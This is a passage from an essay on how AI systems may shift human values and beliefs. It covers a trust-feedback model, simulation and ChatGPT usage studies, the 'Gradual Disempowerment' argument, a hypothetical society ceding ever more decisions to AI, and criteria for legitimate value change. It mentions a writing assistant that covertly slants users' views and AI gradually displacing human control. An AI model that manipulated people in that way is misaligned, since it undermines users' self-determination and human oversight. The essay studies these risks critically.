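In the model, a group of people and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes their own noisy measurements and also consults the AI, which has learned from everyone in the group. The mistake is that people treat the AI as a separate source. If a woman leans slightly toward one answer, the AI picks this up and repeats it, and she counts her own opinion twice. Let N be the number of people and AI systems together, λ<sub>1</sub> how much the AI trusts each person, and λ<sub>2</sub> how much each person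 trusts the AI, where 1 means as much as they trust themselves. The group is certain to settle on a false answer if:

(N − 1)λ<sub>1</sub>λ<sub>2</sub> > 1

With 100 people and one AI, trust of 0.09 on both sides gives 100 × 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.81, and the group finds the truth. Trust of 0.11 gives 1.21, and the group becomes ever more confident of something false. With a million people, almost any trust would be enough to cause this, although Qiu and colleagues point out that people trust each source less as a group grows. The model leaves out conversations between people. It also assumes that there is a true answer, so it fits values only if people can be mistaken about them, or if the worry is about people's growing confidence rather than truth.

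In their simulation, Qiu and colleagues used one AI model to play both 100 people debating topics from an internet forum and an authority those people consulted, which knew only what the 100 believed. On all four topics, the simulated people ended up clustered near one extreme. They began divided on the legacy of the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, for example, and nearly all agreed after 200 rounds. But the researchers had told the simulated people how much to trust the authority. Real people may be more stubborn, and they also have friends and newspapers to consult.

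The real data consisted of more than 800,000 conversations with versions of ChatGPT over a year. The researchers measured the variety of users' messages about morality, politics or religion. Variety fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using the cheaper GPT-3.5. The trend turned downward each time a new version replaced an old one, as the hypothesis predicts. When the researchers followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety, but only two were statistically significant. They do not know why the drops happened. They were also measuring what people talked about, and users who ask about fewer topics have not necessarily come to agree on them.

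*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, goes much further, though its claims about culture are mostly conjecture. As Sharma and colleagues summarize the argument, AI systems will become better than people at most jobs, including making culturally important works, and will gradually replace people. As people become less central to the economy and culture, they will be less able to keep either in line with human values. The argument is plausible for culture because until now every song, joke and moral idea has needed people to pass it on, and people have tended to drop the ones that didn't benefit them. If AI systems both write and recommend most of what people read, ideas could spread without benefiting people. Nobody has measured how far this has gone, and people might respond by valuing human work more.

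Sharma and colleagues add an intermediate stage before AI systems replace people, in which teams of people and AI compete with people working alone. If the teams are more productive, they will spread even if their work reflects their members' values less well.

### Four steps from 10% to 90%

Suppose some of these fears are justified, and AI systems help form the values of the people who later decide whether society has relied too much on AI. If those people would approve however things had gone, their approval, like the old clown's, is no evidence that society didn't rely on AI too much.

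Under the present-values rule, people cannot excuse a single decision by predicting that AI will make their descendants grateful for it, but the rule can fail over a series of decisions.

A hypothetical society lets AI systems make 10% of its public decisions, such as who gets parole or a council flat. Its members will accept a rise of at most 20 percentage points. After living with the new share for some years, they find it normal and will accept another 20 points.

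| Step | Share of decisions left to AI | Do members at the time accept it? | Would the first members have accepted it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% to 30% | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 30% to 50% | Yes | No |
| 3 | 50% to 70% | Yes | No |
| 4 | 70% to 90% | Yes | No |

The society's first members would have refused anything above 30%, but it reaches 90% in four steps, with people faithfully applying the values they hold at each step. The society has drifted, much as the young lawyer did. This could happen without the AI persuading anyone. Kanwal and Tran note that people tend to value an option more once they have chosen it, especially if their preference was weak to begin with.

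A defender of the rule could say that the first members should have judged the whole series, since 30% leads to 90% in one of the futures they had to imagine. If they had thought this likely, they could have refused the first step or tried to make a limit of 30% hard to change. This defense is fair, but it requires them to predict how their values will shift, which people seem to do badly.

Refusing would also be wrong in some cases. The same four steps from 10% to 90% could describe the share of adults who may vote instead of the share of decisions left to AI. The society's first voters would have been horrified by anything above 30%, but few people now would want them to have fixed the limit. As with Bob and Diana, we can't tell from the numbers alone whether the series went wrong.

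The two may differ in how each step affects the people who judge the next one. Extending the vote brings in people who were outside the system and can say what was wrong with it. Handing over decisions may leave people less able to judge, because officials who no longer decide parole cases get out of practice and may eventually have to ask an AI whether the AI is deciding well. But this depends on how society makes the change. If prisoners can appeal to a human judge, and researchers count how many released prisoners commit new crimes, people at 70% may have excellent reasons for going to 90%, in which case the first members' limit came from inexperience.

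### Which changes should people resist?

A society that tries to keep AI from changing anyone's values may preserve its present mistakes. Suppose American hospitals in 1945 had used an AI adviser trained on the medical customs of the day. A young doctor uneasy about injecting patients with plutonium might have consulted it, and it could have told him, accurately, that such experiments were normal. If every doctor with doubts had heard the same answer, the experiments might have gone on longer.

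In *The Value Change Problem*, a series of essays, Nora Ammann treats causing illegitimate changes in people's values and preventing legitimate ones as two sides of one problem, and argues that AI systems should do neither. She judges legitimacy by how values change, not by whether the new values are better. Two of her characters, Daniel and Elsa, both come to love jazz, but she objects only to Elsa's case. Loving jazz is not wrong in itself, so her objection must be to how Elsa came to love it.

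Ammann's main criterion is self-determination, or how far people direct the process that changes their values. Self-determination is a matter of degree and presumably includes being able to notice the change and turn back. The slanted writing assistant clearly fails this criterion, since people can hardly direct an influence that they mistake for balanced suggestions. The change in the conservative heir's cousins meets it because, although they had not planned to change, they could watch, argue and go home whenever they liked.

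The criterion is less clear about people who choose to be led. Anthropic stresses that the users in its study were not passive victims, since they repeatedly asked Claude what to do and whether they were wrong. In one sense they directed the whole process, even though they were leaving the decisions to Claude. The society that went from 10% to 90% also chose every step. Self-determination therefore requires more than consent. People should also keep enough skill and independent information to decide differently next time, and a person or society can give these up willingly.

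A mistake can become permanent even when people are able to undo it, if nobody is left who wants to, so reversibility is not as simple a test as it looks. At 90%, the society could still vote to return to 30%, as it could at every earlier step, but by then its members might see no reason to go back and might have nobody trained to take over. To keep a return practical, it would have to go on training parole officers and let them decide some cases every year, which costs money and may mean worse decisions in those cases.

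Some irreversible changes are harmless. A smoker might choose a treatment that permanently removes her craving for cigarettes. She wanted the change, understood it and has lost nothing she valued. Reversibility matters most when people are unsure whether a change is good, and when the change would make them less able to find out.

A society could also try to keep some reviewers uninfluenced. One district might leave 10% of decisions to AI while the rest of the country moved to 30%, and people from both could then judge the same decisions. If both groups approved, that would be better evidence than approval from people who had known only the new system. Society would have to choose the district by lot, since people who volunteer to avoid AI probably distrust it already. The district would also be hard to isolate, because its residents would still read articles written elsewhere with AI help.

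A disagreement between the two groups would not show which was right. The residents might still see something that everyone else no longer sees, or they might be like healthy people who underrate life with an illness. Someone would have to examine their reasons. If they object because they think the AI refuses parole to innocent-looking young men for no reason, the records could show whether it does. If they object only because a machine is deciding, no record will settle the matter, but at least the rest of the country will hear an objection it might no longer have thought of.

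An easier precaution is to write down one's views before the influence begins. Mor Naaman, who worked on the writing experiments, told Science News that he turns to AI only after putting his own thoughts on paper. Before the first step, a society could likewise record what it hopes to gain, what would count as failure and why it would refuse to go above 30%. Later members would be free to reject those reasons, and should if the reasons were bad. But they would have to read them and explain what was wrong with them, which is harder than accepting 50% because it has come to seem normal.
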